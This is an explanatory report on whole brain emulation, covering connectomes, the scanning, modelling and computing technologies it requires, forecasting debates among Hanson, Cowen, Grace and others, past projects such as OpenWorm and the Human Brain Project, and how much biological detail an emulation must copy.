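# Whole brain emulation: the three technologies needed before it is commercially useful

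## What a whole brain emulation is and the three technologies it needs

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the brain's causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Popular writing often calls the idea "mind uploading", and the economist Robin Hanson calls an emulation an "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. The closest so far are a few models of the fruit fly's brain, which follow the fly's real wiring but leave out much of its biology.

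Whole brain emulation interests economists because software is cheap to copy, so one emulation of a skilled worker could become thousands. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan, Hanson described the "age of em", the subject of a 2016 book, as the period after emulations become cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs. Well before then, some emulations might be commercially useful, meaning that they earn more, through paid work or as a paid product, than they cost to make and run. Commercial usefulness requires one technology to record a brain's structure, another to turn the record into a working model, and a third to run the model at an affordable price.

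### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its branching dendrites receive signals from other cells, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. When incoming signals push the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the axon. Neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus fire fairly infrequently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, rising to 10 or 20 in some cortical cells during a task.

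Axons meet other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron, and their strengths change with experience, a process called plasticity. Plasticity is the main reason to think that a good enough copy of a brain would carry over memories and skills, since these appear to lie largely in which neurons connect and how strongly.

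A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. It resembles a circuit diagram that shows every wire but not the components' ratings. Researchers published the first one in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 they published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and researchers have mapped only small pieces of its connectome.

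The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, at the back of the skull. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The same calculation for a later study of five elderly women's brains gives 61 to 73 billion, and the difference between the studies has no clear explanation.

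Synapse counts are less certain than neuron counts. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. The most precise count, 164 trillion give or take 17 percent, covers only the neocortex (most of the brain's folded outer sheet), so the bottom of the wider range is probably too low. The number of synapses matters more than the number of neurons when estimating the cost of an emulation, because synapses outnumber neurons at least a thousandfold and a detailed model has to store data about each one.

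### Emulation and simulation

The standard definition comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the roadmap's terms, an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce a system's outward results, at some suitable level of description, while a simulation mimics the results themselves.

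Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. In their definition, a system's state x(t) changes with its inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a second rule g turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance, when the two start from nearly the same state. It emulates the first if F also equals f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain model probably cannot meet this standard exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference eventually makes two copies diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, in which the model's errors stay below the level of the brain's own noise and its behaviour stays within the range that the original might have shown.

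Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably make up something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation would draw on the memory itself, or report that there was none. An employer would see the same difference whenever the work went beyond the material the imitation had learned from.

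In the interview with Horgan, Hanson compared emulating a brain to moving an old program to a new computer. One way is to watch the program run, guess how it works and write a new program that does the same. The other is to write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then run the old program unchanged. The second way works even if nobody understands the program. Hanson argued that engineers likewise need to know only how each type of brain cell processes signals, not why all those cells together produce thought.

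The comparison holds up to a point. Someone who writes an emulator for an old computer usually has a manual that lists what the processor does with each instruction. Neuroscience has no such manual for brain cells, and compiling one is a large part of the work. Sandberg and Bostrom concede something similar. In their account an emulation needs a database of the brain's low-level parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but researchers also need some theory to recognise which parts and properties belong in the database. (How fine the parts have to be, from whole neurons down to single molecules, is the question of the level of detail.)

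The roadmap also defines levels of success. The first is a complete scan or parts list, which does not yet count as an emulation. Next come a model that shows brain-like activity such as sleeping and waking states, a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning, and a model that keeps most of the memories and skills of the particular brain it copies. Above these is an emulation that can fill a social role, for instance by performing all the tasks of a job normally done by a human. This level is the closest to paid work, and Sandberg and Bostrom think that reaching it depends on no strong metaphysical assumption. They leave aside whether the emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original.

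The first human emulations may not copy a particular person. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects their makers to pool data from many brains to build a generic human model. Such a model would not meet the definition above, which requires a particular brain, but it might still be worth paying for if it had a full capacity to learn.

### From a brain to a running model

One fruit fly's brain has already gone through most of the process, and it shows the order of the steps.

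Technicians first use chemicals to preserve the brain's structure, then remove the brain and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). This destroys the brain, so the method works only on dead tissue. They then scan each section with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show axons that may be only 50 nanometres across. Researchers finished imaging the whole brain of an adult female fly this way in 2018.

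Reconstruction turns the pictures into a connectome. Software lines up the sections, traces each neuron through them and marks the synapses. People then proofread the result, correcting places where the software cut one neuron in two or fused two into one. Proofreading the fly's brain took 33 person-years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

A connectome only maps the brain's cells and connections, so the next step, functional modelling, gives each one the equations and parameter values it needs to process signals as the original did. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this for the fly in 2024, in a very simple form. They gave every neuron the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equation, in which the cell sums its inputs, the sum decays over time, and the cell spikes if the sum reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the likely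 neurotransmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The team fitted only one parameter, a scale factor for all synapses, which they tuned on the fly's well-studied feeding circuit. The model covered about 127,400 neurons, just over the 90% of a brain that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain".

Shiu's group then ran the model by switching on the digital counterparts of taste and touch neurons, followed the activity through the network and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct. The tests covered feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already knew well, so the figure does not show how much of a fly's full range of behavior the model would predict correctly.

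Shiu's model had no body, but an emulation that runs for more than a short time needs one, simulated or robotic, and surroundings to act in. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a body simulator, which converts the brain model's motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, and an environment simulator, which responds to the movement. People who go without sensation or movement develop perceptual and intellectual deficits within days, and an emulated person presumably would too. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a fly-brain model controlling a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae.

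*The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the Eon fly cannot form memories because its model has no rules for plasticity. It is therefore still a simulation by the 2008 standard, since an emulation has to include all the relevant properties of the original, and learning is surely one of them. The roadmap's milestone for an insect includes learning, and the test is to train the animal before the scan and then check whether the emulation still gives the trained response.

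### Three lists of prerequisites

Authors divide this work in different ways. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps the division of the 2008 roadmap. An online study guide to the book, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, summarizes it as scanning in enough detail, processing the scans into a model ("translation") and having enough hardware to run the model ("simulation"). The forecasting review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the same three headings. Hanson lists brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, signal-processing models for every kind of brain cell, and cheap computers. Zanichelli and colleagues name three "core capabilities": recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and "emulation and embodiment", which means building the model, running it and giving it a body.

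| Part of the work | Bostrom (2014) | Hanson (2016) | Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activity in living brains | Not listed | Not listed | Recording brain function |
| Scanning | Scanning | Brain scans | Mapping brain structure |
| Reconstruction | Translation | Not listed separately | Mapping brain structure |
| Functional modelling | Translation | Cell models | Emulation and embodiment |
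| Simulation capacity | Simulation | Cheap computers | Emulation and embodiment |

The first list includes cell modelling in data processing (Bostrom's "translation"), while Hanson lists it as a separate technology. The difference is mostly one of emphasis. Hanson doesn't list the tracing of neurons through millions of images, presumably because he counts it as part of getting a usable scan.

Only the 2025 list requires recordings of living brains, and this disagreement is more substantial. Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether researchers could deduce what a neuron does from its image alone. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the problem unsolved. They want recordings both to set the parameter values that wiring doesn't determine and to check the finished model against the activity of a real brain. But no experiment has recorded 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike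 precision, and they expect recordings on that scale to remain infeasible in mammals for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then apply that knowledge to scans of larger brains.

If that plan works, a human emulation would need a detailed scan of one brain and cell models that researchers had developed on other brains, which is close to Hanson's list. Researchers would use recordings from living brains in that work, but the person whose brain was scanned would not have to supply a complete set. If the plan fails, the 2025 list includes a requirement that nobody knows how to meet for a human.

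This report therefore counts recordings from living brains as part of functional modelling, and uses Bostrom's three technologies under plainer names. Scanning means preserving a brain and recording its structure, and where necessary its chemistry, at the resolution the emulation requires. Data processing turns the raw scan into a runnable model in two stages, reconstruction and functional modelling. They need separate treatment because tracing neurons has become far cheaper since 2008, while working out what neurons do from how they look remains a research problem. Simulation capacity is the processing speed, memory and communication bandwidth available to run the finished model, and their price.

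## Why forecasters watch the technologies rather than past attempts

Two sympathetic readers of Hanson's 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, soon doubted its forecast. One, the neuroscientist Daniel Levitin, reviewed it for the *Wall Street Journal*. *Wall Street Journal on Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reprints long extracts from the review. Levitin liked the book but found one weak point. He wrote that if engineers were as close to emulating human brains as Hanson's predictions required, they should already have emulated an ant's brain, a Venus flytrap or even tree bark.

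The economist Tyler Cowen went further and said that the age of em would not happen. In Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson's "Age of Em" actually will happen?* (2016), he gave three reasons, and admitted that all of them deferred to other people. The neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned emulations to him, and most of their profession did not seem to be thinking about them. Believers in emulation claimed expertise in many fields, including physics and computer science, but Cowen thought this breadth counted for little unless it persuaded the specialists. Market prices did not reflect the idea either, and even buyers of hundred-year bonds did not seem to allow for such an upheaval.

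### Hanson's reply

In *Tyler Says Never Ems* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that nobody should expect a buzz about something that may be a century away. A typical telephone expert would not have mentioned cell phones in 1960 or smartphones in 1980, and phone companies' share prices didn't reflect either, although some people foresaw both technologies decades ahead. Hanson thought betting markets on those specific questions would have shown they were coming, but nobody had created any.

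Cowen's point about bonds also fails on arithmetic. If a hundred-year bond sells at face value and pays 4 percent, the payments due after the first fifty years make up only about 14 percent of its price. A trader who saw a one-in-ten chance that emulations would make those payments worthless would mark the bond down by 1.4 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Hanson's estimate for emulations was "within roughly a century or so", and the effect would be even smaller that far ahead.

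Hanson deferred to neuroscientists only on how hard it is to scan and model brain cells. He claimed that nearly all of them, if asked directly, would agree that computer models of cells' key signal processing will come eventually. Levitin apparently agreed. In a comment under the post, evidently his, he wrote that he was quibbling over the time scale and not the substance. Both men cited artificial replacements for the senses as proof that such models are possible, and the comment includes cochlear implants as an example. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the designers of a cochlear implant try to give the auditory nerve a usable signal and do not derive the device from a scan of anyone's ear. In the 2008 roadmap's terms, the implant is closer to a simulation than to an emulation.

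Hanson would ask neuroscientists who build computer models of cells two narrower questions. Once researchers understand brain cells well, how many bits will it take to store the current state of one inactive cell? And how many processing steps per second will it take to mimic the signal processing of one active cell? The questions are separate because a computer has to store the state of every cell but only needs to process signals for the active ones. If a brain has N cells, a fraction *a* of them is active at a given moment, and the answers are *b* bits and *s* steps per second, then the emulation needs roughly N × *b* bits of memory and N × *a* × *s* steps per second.

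People who project the cost of computing can use those totals to estimate when the hardware will become cheap. Economists can then work out what cheap emulations would do to the economy, and people who study other possible upheavals can judge whether one of those would come first. Hanson complained that Cowen had treated neuroscientists' silence as a verdict on all of these steps, when most neuroscientists have no special knowledge of any step after the first.

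However, both questions are conditional on researchers already understanding brain cells well. The date at the end of the chain is therefore when computing becomes cheap enough. The first emulation would come at that date only if scanning and cell models are ready by then.

Cowen's remark about the profession is now dated, since some neuroscientists discuss brain emulation in public and measure its progress. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a study, co-written by the institute's Anton Arkhipov, that gauges this progress in five species: a roundworm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human.

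### The argument, premise by premise

Hanson's reply defends his book and does not set out a forecasting method. This section therefore assembles the case for watching the technologies from several authors and reconstructs some of its steps.

1. An emulation needs scanning, data processing and simulation capacity, each good enough to pass some minimum. Hanson states this, as do Sandberg and Bostrom.
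2. Until all three pass, the model cannot do a person's job, so nobody pays for its work. Hanson argued this in a 2011 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).
3. Sales of emulated labour therefore stay at zero, and emulation projects keep failing, whether success is five years away or fifty. This is a reconstruction, though it fits Hanson's remarks about telephones.
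4. Each technology has customers who care nothing about emulation, so it improves anyway and leaves its own record of price and performance. This is also a reconstruction. The nearest statement is Sandberg and Bostrom's, that complete scans, parts lists and emulations of small pieces of brain would be useful in themselves.
5. Most technologies improve fairly smoothly, so a forecaster can extend those records. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2014 study guide to Bostrom's book, holds this view of technology in general.

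If the premises hold, a failed attempt shows that at least one technology was missing, but not which one or how far it was from ready. The technologies can advance at very different speeds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats scanning and functional modelling as largely independent problems. From outside, a project with a scan but no model would look the same as one with neither.

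Sandberg and Bostrom instead estimate how much scanning, storage and computation an emulation would need at each level of biological detail. They then combine these estimates with scenarios for future scanning and computing to calculate the earliest date at which the resources would be available at a given price. Because this method needs no record of past emulations, it can be used before anyone has made one. Sandberg later built a statistical model of arrival dates along the same lines.

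Hanson's 2008 essay "Emulations Go Foom", reprinted in the debate volume, gives a reason to expect many attempts to fail even shortly before one succeeds. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. But no investor would risk a trillion dollars on a 1 percent chance of building one, because too many people make wild claims. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Few investors tolerate a decade of losses, so most groups would give up within that time, and later groups would learn from their failures which methods to avoid.

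In that scenario, many failures would not be evidence that success is far off. But dozens of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars each on human emulation would be hard to miss. In 2016 Cowen asked whether share prices showed a bubble in firms that make emulations, and he found none. This was some evidence that investors did not yet think a billion dollars would buy even a 1 percent chance of success. Hanson would not want anyone to rely on that signal. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said that the change will not come soon but could take only five years once it starts, so people should prepare before the signs are clear.

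### Is there a sharp threshold?

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, that a nearly good enough emulation is worth nearly nothing. Hanson usually argues that innovation arrives in many small pieces, and he spent most of the 2011 debate resisting Yudkowsky's view that one AI project could suddenly leap ahead of the world. But he conceded that emulation was an exception. He said that its makers have nothing that works until an emulation functions, and then they have one that works as well as a person and can be copied many times. He compared it to a radio signal from aliens, which is noise until somebody decodes it and then provides a great deal of information. Yudkowsky compared it to a telephone number, because dialling 90 percent of the digits correctly does not partly connect the call.

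These analogies don't fit brains in every respect, since someone can lose many neurons to a small stroke and still go to work. But the surviving neurons still follow the right rules, whereas an error in a cell model would affect every cell of that type. The threshold is therefore plausible for errors in functional modelling and less plausible for scattered errors in a scan. No experiment has measured how sharp it is for either kind of error.

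To be commercially useful, an emulation must also be cheap enough. Hanson noted in a 2008 essay that an emulation that costs more than any human wage has little direct value, so even a working one might earn nothing at first. But he expected news of a working emulation, however expensive, to attract enormous investment in the race. Forecasters who watched only for successful attempts would therefore get some warning if computing were the last technology to arrive, but little if the hardware were already cheap.

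Grace gave another reason to expect a jump in a comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. She wrote that technology almost always advances smoothly, but that emulation could be different because its makers would in effect steal a finished design instead of building one up. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby, people might improve their lock-picking tools for years without getting any of it, and then get all of it at once. A forecaster could learn a good deal by measuring how good the tools were, but nothing from how much had been stolen so far.

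The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the analogy was apt in a way but left out the possibilities between copying a brain and understanding one. As researchers learned more, they could reduce the computing that an emulation needs, reproduce particular features of human thought, or borrow principles for other kinds of AI. Some of these products might outperform people in particular domains before any emulation was cheap enough to replace human workers generally. Grace agreed that there was a continuum but still expected a jump over much of it wherever copying produced a large part of the result. She revised the analogy to many locked boxes, which people open with some mixture of better lock picks and a better understanding of nanotechnology. She also said she could not think of anything else that people try to copy in this way, so there is no track record to check the idea against.

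Christiano and Grace disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* discusses whether Christiano's general rule, that people make a bad version of a thing before a good one, extends to emulation. In 2014 Christiano guessed that emulation was "particularly likely to result in a big jump", especially if imaging and computing became good while neuroscience stayed poor. But he thought the same reasoning made emulation somewhat unlikely, because growing knowledge of the brain would speed up other AI first.

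Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who opposes emulation research because of the risks from AI, expects a long run of partial brain emulations before the first whole one. The term covers anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, such as an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, along with the tools for making it. Some parts of the brain are much easier to reach and model than others, so researchers would emulate those first, and AI developers could use the results long before anyone had a whole emulation. As a sign of demand, Benson-Tilsen cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that employs neuroscientists to look for the brain's "core algorithm".

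If this is right, the second premise is true only of a narrow product, emulated people who do whole jobs. Sales of partial products would then give some information about progress in functional modelling. But Benson-Tilsen concedes that brain research seems to have contributed little to AI so far, and attributes this to the research being hard and at an early stage. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that an emulation that reproduced fast electrical signalling but not learning would be of little use, about as useful as a current language model. Hanson's threshold therefore still largely applies to the product that an employer would want.

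### Three past attempts

If the argument is right, past failures will give little information until someone sorts them by which technology was missing. Three well-known projects can be used to test this.

| Project | Promise | Money | Result | Missing technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (since 2011) | A complete, realistic model of the roundworm *C. elegans* | Mostly volunteers' time, plus about 120,000 dollars from crowdfunding in 2014 | Papers, software and a simulated body, but no realistic whole-brain simulation | Functional modelling |
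| Blue Brain Project (2005–2024) | A detailed model of rat cortex, leading to whole brains | Mainly Swiss public funds | A 2015 model of about 31,000 neurons of rat cortex, and larger models later | Scanning and functional modelling |
| Human Brain Project (2013–2023) | A simulation of the human brain | About 1 billion euros announced, about 600 million spent | Brain atlases, shared computing services and brain-inspired computers, but no simulated human brain | All three |

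Work on the nematode *C. elegans* comes closest to a controlled experiment, because for decades functional modelling has been the only one of the three technologies clearly missing. Researchers have had the worm's connectome since 1986, and an ordinary computer can run a model of so few neurons. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes the attempts from a 1991 model of the worm's movement, through two plans of the late 1990s that came to nothing, to a 2004 model from Hiroshima University. The Hiroshima model reacted to a virtual poke on the head and did little else. Nobody knew the electrical properties of the real neurons, so the researchers used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction. Many sets of values can produce that reaction, and most of them will get the rest of the worm's behaviour wrong.

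OpenWorm began with a tweet on 1 January 2010, in which the engineer Giovanni Idili made a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole brain of the worm *C. elegans*. Stephen Larson, then a neuroscience graduate student, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had a team. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* quotes Larson telling CNN in 2015 that the project was only 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be. According to Asterisk, OpenWorm has made no substantial progress on a true whole-brain simulation since then, for lack of data. The standard way to measure a neuron's electrical behaviour was to place an electrode on it by hand, which a skilled researcher could do for about three neurons at a time.

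David Dalrymple, then at MIT, saw that problem early and started a separate project, Nemaload, to get the data from living worms by switching neurons on and off with light. In 2011 Dalrymple put the chance of a complete functional simulation at 76 percent by June 2014 and 99.8 percent by January 2020, but dropped Nemaload in 2012. The problem was still open in 2025. The forecast was wrong only about functional modelling, because the wiring diagram and the computers were already available. A forecaster who extended the trend in either wiring diagrams or computers would have made the same mistake.

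Blue Brain failed for a different reason. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the project at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and said in 2009 that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The 2015 model covered about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. Markram's team recorded and traced a sample of real cells, then used statistical rules to place the rest and predict their connections. The model therefore represented typical rat cortex rather than the cortex of a particular rat. Even with perfect cell models, it could not have reproduced anything an individual animal had learned, because the team had no scan containing that information. The project did make progress on computing by showing that researchers could run tens of thousands of detailed cell models.

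The Human Brain Project was also Markram's idea, and many neuroscientists called it unrealistic from the start. Asterisk describes its goals as ambitious yet vague. A forecaster who had checked the technologies in 2013 would have agreed with the critics. The only complete connectome then was a worm's, nobody could set the parameters of even that worm's neurons, and the supercomputers in the project's plans did not exist yet. Forecasters could therefore learn almost nothing new from the project's failure about how far away human emulation was. But the failure did make emulation harder to reach, because it left a stigma on brain simulation that later researchers have had to work around.

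Forecasters could have predicted the outcome of Europe's billion-euro Human Brain Project by looking at the technologies, which supports the argument for watching them. The argument fits attempts to emulate the worm C. elegans less well, because forecasters could learn something from the repeated failures but nothing from the trends in scanning and computing.

### The technology that only attempts can measure

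The case for ignoring past attempts is weakest for functional modelling. Scanning has a price per cubic millimetre of tissue and computing has a price per operation, and buyers outside the field keep both prices falling, but functional modelling has no comparable unit. Grace's study guide lists measuring progress in neuroscience as a research project someone should take on, and notes that good metrics seem hard to find. Sandberg and Bostrom propose calculating the earliest date for an emulation from trends in scanning and computing. In the 2011 debate, Hanson said it would be most disruptive if the modelling of brain cells were the last technology to arrive, because its date is the hardest to predict.

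To find out whether they can turn a brain's structure into its function, researchers have to build a model from the structure and compare it with the living animal. Even failed attempts to emulate small animals are therefore measurements of this technology, and at present the best ones available. Sandberg and Bostrom call experiments with limited emulations indispensable. They also adopt computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and design experiments that would expose the false ones. Under that rule, emulating the worm is one of the first experiments to run.

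Researchers can run useful tests without emulating a whole animal, as a defender of the original argument could point out. They can check whether a model of one neuron predicts the real cell's spikes, or whether a synapse's size in an image predicts its strength, and track the results from year to year. These tests cost much less, but researchers will still have to try a whole brain at some point, because small errors in single cells can build up across a network and a test that lasts a few seconds cannot show whether the model will learn as the animal does.

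Early failures to emulate the worm show that the measuring tools were missing, but give little sign of how hard the modelling is with good data. Before about 2014 nobody could watch all of the worm's neurons at once, and OpenWorm's history lists an MIT technique from May that year as something that might fill the remaining gap in the data. Asterisk's article argues that the tools now exist and that the next step is to use them on thousands of worms. If well-funded groups collect those recordings and still cannot predict what a worm will do, that will be stronger evidence that the modelling is hard than the previous 25 years of failures. A success would not transfer directly to people, because worm neurons mostly signal without the spikes that human neurons use, but it would be the first evidence that anyone can do this modelling for a whole nervous system.

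This evidence also bears on Levitin's example of the ant. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons, less than twice as many as a fruit fly, and the fly-brain models of 2024 to 2026 go part of the way to what he asked for, though they cannot yet learn. His objection raised a good question about functional modelling, but it was too broad as a judgement on all three technologies, because scanning and computing can advance for years without producing an emulated insect.

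## Choosing how much biological detail to copy

A forecaster has to decide how much biological detail the emulation will copy before judging how close the three technologies are, because the wrong choice will distort all three judgments. If strength is all that matters about a synapse, the scan only has to show each synapse's size, data processing has to convert size into strength, and the computer has to store one number per synapse. If the synapse's receptor proteins also matter, the scan has to identify them, researchers need equations for what they do, and the computer has to store several numbers for each of more than 100 trillion synapses.

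### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala proposed a list of levels of detail at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. Higher-numbered levels are more detailed, and from level 4 onwards each level includes everything in the previous one.

1. Computational module: information and the rules for processing it, as in classic AI programs. It leaves out the brain's anatomy.
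2. Brain region connectivity: regions and the connections between them that all members of a species share. It leaves out neurons, and with them most of what makes a brain individual.
3. Analog network population model: the average activity of neurons or groups of neurons. It leaves out single spikes.
4. Spiking neural network: each neuron's spikes and the changing state of each synapse. It leaves out most of the cell's shape and electrical machinery.
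5. Electrophysiology: ion channels (pores that let charged atoms cross the cell's membrane), with the voltages and currents in each small compartment of the cell. It leaves out most of the cell's chemistry.
6. Metabolome: concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules that cells make and consume. It leaves out the amounts of proteins.
7. Proteome: concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes. It leaves out how proteins combine.
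8. States of protein complexes: how proteins join into working units. It leaves out where those units sit.
9. Distribution of complexes: their positions and the cell's internal geometry. It leaves out individual molecules.
10. Single molecules: the position and random behaviour of each one. It leaves out quantum effects.
11. Quantum: interactions within and between molecules. It leaves out nothing known to affect the brain.

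Shiu's 2024 fly model is at level 4, and Blue Brain's model of rat cortex is at level 5.

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would suffice. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Another two thought that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once researchers had learned what to leave out. If those two are right, the first emulation will cost much more to run than its successors. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and internal chemistry would probably take level 6 or finer. These were all untested guesses by people who had come to discuss how to build emulations.

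The middle levels are attractive because both ends of the list are difficult. A level 1 model needs little computing, but its builders would have to understand how the mind works. The builders of a level 10 model could rely mostly on well-understood mechanics, but they would have to locate and simulate every molecule.

### Scale separation

A middle level of detail can suffice only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that its larger or slower features follow their own rules, so a model can predict them without tracking the smaller, faster ones. Turbulent water lacks this property, so nobody can predict its large swirls without simulating the small ones.

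An old microprocessor can be emulated without copying all of its physics. Volunteers in the Visual6502 project stripped the casing from a chip of the type that ran the Atari game console, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording report in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that the simulated chip was accurate enough to run classic video games. According to Visual6502, the simulation ignores resistance, capacitance and leaking current, and its transistors switch instantly. These omissions don't affect the games because the chip's logic depends only on which transistors are on and which are off.

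Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the cut-off in the brain might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths could replace the detailed chemistry, or at a somewhat finer level, where a model could track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They think a cut-off coarser than the neuron is less likely. Experiments support this view, since stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it has sensed. If no cut-off exists at a level that computers can handle, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

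### The case for molecular detail

In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the physicist Richard Jones sees no reason to expect the brain to have a "digital abstraction layer", a level at which it can be simulated without simulating the physics underneath, because nobody designed the brain. Jones accepts that a phone's processor can be simulated without its atoms, since its designers gave the circuit elements clear thresholds so that many different arrangements of atoms produce the same output. Processing information also alters the brain physically, as synapses strengthen and connections change.

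Jones regards the molecule as the basic unit of biological information processing. Ion channels open when a voltage changes their shape. Other proteins change shape to release neurotransmitter, to detect it, and to strengthen the synapse afterwards. In 1995 Dennis Bray pointed out that a single protein can act as a logic gate, because its chemical activity depends on which other molecules have attached to it. Single-celled organisms use circuits of such proteins to find food. Neurons inherited this machinery and added fast electrical signals. Jones concludes that a wiring diagram is necessary but far from sufficient. A true simulation would also have to include the location, number and state of the relevant molecules, which Jones considers beyond any foreseeable computer.

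In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson answered that evolution does design things, and that its designs also use modules and abstraction. For example, bodies have one main type of muscle, which creates force for many purposes. Jones's argument would apply equally to bones, lungs and blood, yet engineers have built working replacements for organs without modelling their molecules. Jones also speculates that the randomness of molecular processes might rule out uploading in principle. Hanson replied that randomness is easy to emulate. Sandberg and Bostrom agree, unless the brain's noise contains a hidden pattern that matters, and they know of no evidence that it does.

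Hanson's earlier post *Signal Mappers Decouple* gives a more general reason to expect a cut-off. Any signal processor has far more physical variables than signals. To relate input to output reliably, it has to insulate the signals from nearly all the other variables, so a model needs only the signals and the rules that connect them. As evidence, Hanson notes that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters. But small doses of some drugs transform mood and perception, which is a reason not to leave out too much chemistry.

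Hanson was replying to the writer Tim Lee, who argued that without a designer's specification, anyone who models a natural system has to guess which details matter, and small errors will then grow as they do in a weather forecast. Hanson's answer was that weather does not process signals, so nothing selected it to insulate signals from other physical details. But selection does not always produce a system that a digital description fully captures. The engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip, and the resulting circuit relied on stray electrical effects that such a description leaves out.

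Thompson's circuit evolved on a single chip, while brains must keep working through fevers, growth and the constant replacement of their proteins. Evolution should therefore have favoured brains that tolerate molecular variation. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, mention one example, in which redundant ion channels keep a neuron's electrical behaviour steady as the temperature changes.

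A model may not have to track each molecule, although Jones is right that molecules carry out a neuron's functions. A neuron has thousands of ion channels, and their combined effect can be regular even though each opens at random. The case for tracking individual molecules is stronger inside a synapse, where some kinds of molecule are so scarce that chance affects the outcome. Even there, Sandberg and Bostrom think modeling the molecules' statistics may be enough.

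Jones also sets a higher standard than an employer would, by requiring the simulation to predict what a particular individual will do. Hanson would settle for the equivalent of a human brain on mild drugs. Hanson concedes, though, that nobody knows how many signal variables a brain has, so the insulation argument gives a reason to expect a cut-off but doesn't show where it lies.

### Dendrites, chemicals, glia, gap junctions and plasticity

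Much of the disagreement about levels concerns features that simple models omit. Most level 4 models treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. In real dendrites, inputs can interact before they reach the cell body, so one neuron may perform some of the computation of a small network. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review which found that models with a few compartments per neuron can achieve most computations of known biological importance, with some dendritic processing as a possible exception. That would put the requirement between levels 4 and 5. Meeting it would require little extra scanning, because the scan has to follow every dendrite anyway to find the synapses.

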